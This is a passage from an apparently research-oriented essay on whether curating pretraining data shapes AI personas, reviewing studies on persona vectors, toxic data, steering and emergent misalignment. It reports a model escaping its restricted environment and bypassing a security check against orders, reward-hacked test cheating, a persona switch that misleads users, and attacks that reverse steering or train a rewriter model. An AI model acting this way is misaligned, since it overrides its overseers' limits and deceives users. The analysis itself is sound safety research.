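### Persistence that looks like drift

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model had orders to post its results only in an internal chat channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so it could publish, where earlier models had given up. In another case, it got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it was open about what it was doing.

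OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each action can seem acceptable by itself. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept the model aligned for longer. In the several weeks after access resumed, it saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

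These incidents may not involve persona drift at all. Nothing in the account suggests the model had taken on a different character, since it was still trying to finish the task. Reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks, so if improperly getting around an obstacle sometimes earned a reward in training, the model would have learned to do it and would have this tendency from the first step of a run. If it improperly gets around one obstacle in 1,000, about 26% of long runs with 300 obstacles would include an incident, even though the model's behaviour never changed.

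A developer could tell these explanations apart by putting the same obstacle early in some runs and late in others. If drift is the cause, the model should behave more dangerously when the obstacle comes late, whereas timing should make no difference if the cause is learned persistence. If the model has forgotten its instructions, repeating them just before the obstacle should help. OpenAI's success with training the model to remember suggests forgetting was part of the problem.

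Curation probably does little to correct a model's learned habit of persisting when it reaches a barrier. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, documents about aligned AI did not significantly change average scores on agent tasks. Rewarding the model for stopping and asking instead acts on that habit directly.

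## Does curation change something that these three quantities miss?

When we describe curation in terms of availability, likelihood and effort, we assume that a model contains a set of personas and that training changes how much weight each one has. Curation might also change how the network represents a persona, or give the network values that appear in every voice it writes. Some behaviour might not come from any persona, in which case editing the characters in a corpus would hardly affect it.

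### When trait directions appear

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a trait, like those used for steering and for the unlearning method PACE. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows four of them (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using copies of the model that its developers saved during training and published. At 17 points in pretraining, the researchers had the model write about a character called Alex, first described as having the trait and then as having its opposite. They kept the coherent texts that fit the description and computed the vector as the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text.

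The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent sentences. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early copies of the model could steer the finished assistant, though those from later copies worked better.

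The early vectors' cosine similarity to the final ones started at about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in such a large space score close to 0. Adding an early vector therefore moves the activations along the final direction by only about 0.3 of the vector's length, which may explain its weaker effect. The evil texts also became more sadistic as training went on.

Post-training reduced the vectors' effects but did not eliminate them. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector, preference training weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. The results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

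These findings support the view that curation rarely removes a persona. Suppose a filter deleted 99% of the villainous text from OLMo-3's corpus. If such text is spread evenly, the model would still train on over four times as much of it during pretraining as it had when the evil vector appeared. A trait that needs so little text may be hard to prevent, even in early pretraining, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue is the natural time to intervene. They didn't vary the corpus, so their experiment can't settle whether filtering would prevent the trait. A model may also learn a trait less well when the same amount of relevant text is spread among far more text about other things.

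### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied how a trait's share of the corpus affects its representation. A network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts must partly share a direction. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, with any other concept. For N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

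√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is 0.43. In a toy transformer of that size, most concepts had an entanglement of about 0.8. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled, but its entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity shares a direction with some harmless concept, a developer who pushes against toxicity will damage the harmless concept too.

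The main experiment used language models with a billion parameters, all trained on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text. Some were also trained on text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts of up to 25%. The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss is the model's average penalty on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

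| Treatment | Toxicity, clean corpus | Loss, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

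The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it hardly affected either model's loss. Strong steering made the 4chan model much worse at predicting text, so some of its low toxicity may come from output that no longer makes much sense. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, steering became less effective, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

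Preference training gained much more from the 4chan text than supervised fine-tuning did. This may be because preference training shows a model good and bad answers side by side, so it can use a clear distinction between them, while supervised fine-tuning shows only good ones. Preference training was also the stage that weakened the evil vector in OLMo-3.

More of a bad voice in the corpus can therefore make that voice harder to reach later. The added text raises the voice's prior probability, but it also gives the developer a cleaner direction to push against, which can lower that probability by more than the text raised it. Li and colleagues showed this for small models and for toxicity, which is easy to recognise from a few words. Deception is harder to recognise, so adding more of it to the corpus might not help in the same way.

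### A direction that works both ways

An attacker can use a clean direction too. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that the better a model separates good from bad, the easier it may be to reverse its behaviour. An attacker with the weights can add the direction for "bad" that a developer would subtract. This is an opinion article with no experiment, but the log-odds equation of Bigelow and colleagues shows how both effects can occur together, since m units of steering add a × m to a persona's log-odds.

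| | Villain text removed | Villain text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting log-odds | −4.6 (1 in 100) | −3.0 (1 in 21) |
| Effect of one unit of steering (a) | 1 | 2 |
| Log-odds after the developer steers three units against the villain | −7.6 (1 in 2,000) | −9.0 (1 in 8,100) |
| Units an attacker needs for even odds, starting without the developer's steering | 4.6 | 1.5 |

Keeping the villain text makes the finished model safer in ordinary use. Someone who can only write prompts has to supply 9.0 nats of evidence instead of 7.6. But an attacker who has the weights needs only a third as much steering.

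West and Aydin expect the paradox to apply to prompts as well, and they cite Wolf and colleagues, whose chat model gave more evidence per sentence than its base model. The 4chan experiment does not support this. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. With strong steering against toxicity, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, a gap of only 15 requests out of 200 that may be due to chance.

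A third attack in the article bypasses the model's personas. The attacker lets a well-behaved model answer normally, then has a second model rewrite the answer to fit other values. Training the second model takes pairs of good and bad texts. A good assistant will refuse to turn a fair text into propaganda but will do the reverse, so the attacker collects its corrections of propaganda and trains the second model to undo them. No edit to the first model's corpus prevents this, and a better assistant produces better training pairs.

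The idea that curation changes representations therefore limits the claim without refuting it. The personas remain available, and curation still changes the effort needed to reach them. But a developer can't work out that effort from the prior alone, because curation also changes how far one unit of steering moves the odds and can change a prompt's evidence rate.

### Where harmful features come from

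If pretraining builds these representations, we should be able to find the pretraining text that produced them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried this for the broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrowly harmful answers. They fine-tuned copies of four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and other copies on good advice about the same subject. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept, to compare the copies.

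Fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened those for refusal and for being an assistant. Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 made a well-behaved model misbehave when the researchers steered with them. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never made the model misbehave.

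Vetter and colleagues next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. Many of the top documents described fictional villains, coercive control or people who justify violence as self-defence. These documents came mostly from fan pages about fictional characters and from political blogs. The sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject, which is a problem for a filter that selects by topic.

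The researchers then turned some of these documents into training examples by adding a question before each one. When the answers were the original human text with only light cleaning, fine-tuning produced few misaligned answers and a lot of nonsense. They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on a thousand of these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for examples inspired by random documents.

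The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, and that the synthetic examples point to this persona efficiently. In terms of features, the claim would be that the corpus supplies a villainous persona and later training makes the model answer as that persona. However, the human texts may have failed only because they don't read like an assistant's replies. The models' real corpora are also secret, so the million documents came from a similar public corpus. And a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Removing such documents and training again would test this, but the researchers couldn't afford to.

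### Values formed or voices selected

Binding assumes that pretraining produces a cast of characters and that post-training picks one. Aydin and West also co-wrote *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), which proposes that pretraining should form a single character with values of its own. It argues that a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning in pretraining, along with whatever values the raw text contains, and that values added afterwards are only a thin layer on top.

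The group therefore wants to present the corpus as one individual's experience. For example, a developer would introduce the text of *Moby Dick* with a remark by a first-person narrator who is reading the book today. The narrator would also meet other people and learn things in a sensible order. Because all the training data would be presented as this narrator's experience, the group expects values attached to the narrator to be more deeply ingrained. It regards whether the result is a real person or a stable simulation as a philosophical question that matters less in practice.

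*Alignment Pretraining* finds that pretraining effects survive post-training, but a change of prior also predicts this. Three other observations would better distinguish the two accounts.

- **Order.** In an ideal mixture, documents change the villain's odds by the product of their likelihood ratios, which is the same in any order. If values form early, the same documents should have more effect at the start of training than at the end. Real networks tend to forget old lessons, which makes an advantage for early documents all the more telling.
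- **Resistance to reversal.** Suppose two models show the villain equally often, at log-odds of −7, but one owes this to early curation and the other to post-training. If each harmful example adds 0.1 nats, both should reach even odds after 70 examples. Deep roots would mean that the first model needs many more. A researcher would also have to check that each example is equally strong evidence for both models.
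- **Other voices.** Values that belong to the whole network should affect every character it writes, so even a villain written on request would be half-hearted. If only the prior has changed, he should be as nasty as ever.

The evidence on order is mixed. In Minder and colleagues' study, reflections reduced risky choices only when a model saw them from the start, but the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* worked about as well at the very end. *Alignment Pretraining* also tested harmful fine-tuning but didn't measure how long each model took to change, so we can learn little about reversal from those tests. Neither study used the continuous first-person narrator that the proposal describes.

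For now, the idea of formed values mostly restates the claim, since nearly everything observed so far also fits a strong prior for a good persona. The main exception is the result on order. If it holds up in more training runs, it would limit the claim by showing that we can't predict how long a prior will last from its size. *Formal Raising* (2026) also points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would inspect or check the values it conveys.

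### Behaviour without a persona

Post-training, at least, can affect text outside the Assistant's voice. In their account of persona selection, researchers at Anthropic describe giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide Claude's task. Heads means a probability puzzle about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers tried 25 such pairs of tasks, testing each pair with the preferred task as heads and again with it as tails. The post-trained model generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability.

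The researchers discuss several explanations. At one extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, with aims of its own and the Assistant as its mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims, and the Assistant's preferences have merely carried over to the other characters. The network might also be telling a story in which events tend to favor the Assistant. They don't think the existing evidence decides between these views.

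A router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona answers, lies between the extremes. Suppose a model has learned two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. If it switches, Bob's answers are honest, so a search for a deceptive persona would find nothing, even though the model as a whole misleads its users. A context-dependent prior can describe when Bob appears, but the deception comes from the rule for switching.

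Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Post-training seems to teach a model little that is fundamentally new, and reusing characters the model can already write is an easy way to produce the answers that post-training rewards. But networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Anthropic is more confident that personas are an important part of the explanation than that they are all of it.

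Critics focus on reinforcement learning. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a hypothetical model with a rude persona, Larry, and two more helpful ones, Bob and Alice. Supervised fine-tuning makes Larry less likely without erasing him, but according to the essay, reinforcement learning probably does more than choose among the three. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes a model whose reasoning is usually about as good as the writing of someone with an IQ of 160, and occasionally as good as that of someone with an IQ of 200. If training rewards the best attempts, it may soon favour reasoning that no author in the corpus could have produced. On this view, there is little reason to expect a heavily trained Claude to resemble a human with the same quirks.

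The formula for rewards shows how a habit could spread without any change of persona. Suppose that every persona, good or bad, would use the same cheat on a test once in a million attempts. If cheating earns 1 more point of reward and the penalty coefficient τ is 0.05, training adds 20 nats to the log-odds of cheating, which raises the odds to about 485 to 1 in favour. The personas keep their old weights because all of them now cheat, so removing villains from the corpus would not have helped. In practice, the model has to produce the cheat during training before it can be rewarded, so a very rare cheat may never spread.

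This possibility limits the claim more than the others do. The claim is about a model's personas, so it may be right about all of them and still not cover a habit that training has rewarded in every persona. This would matter much less if most dangerous behaviour came from personas, though nobody knows what share does. Reinforcement learning barely changed how strongly OLMo-3 expressed the four traits, but that is one 7-billion-parameter model, and none of the traits was a tendency to cheat.

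Steering is one way to test whether a particular behaviour comes from a persona. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for the assistant role in a Llama model corrupted by bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 22.9% to 1.7%, so the misbehaviour depended heavily on which persona was answering. A developer could run the same test on a model that has learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. If the model keeps cheating however strongly the developer steers it towards an honest persona, the cheating probably doesn't come from a persona, and the remedy is to change the rewards.
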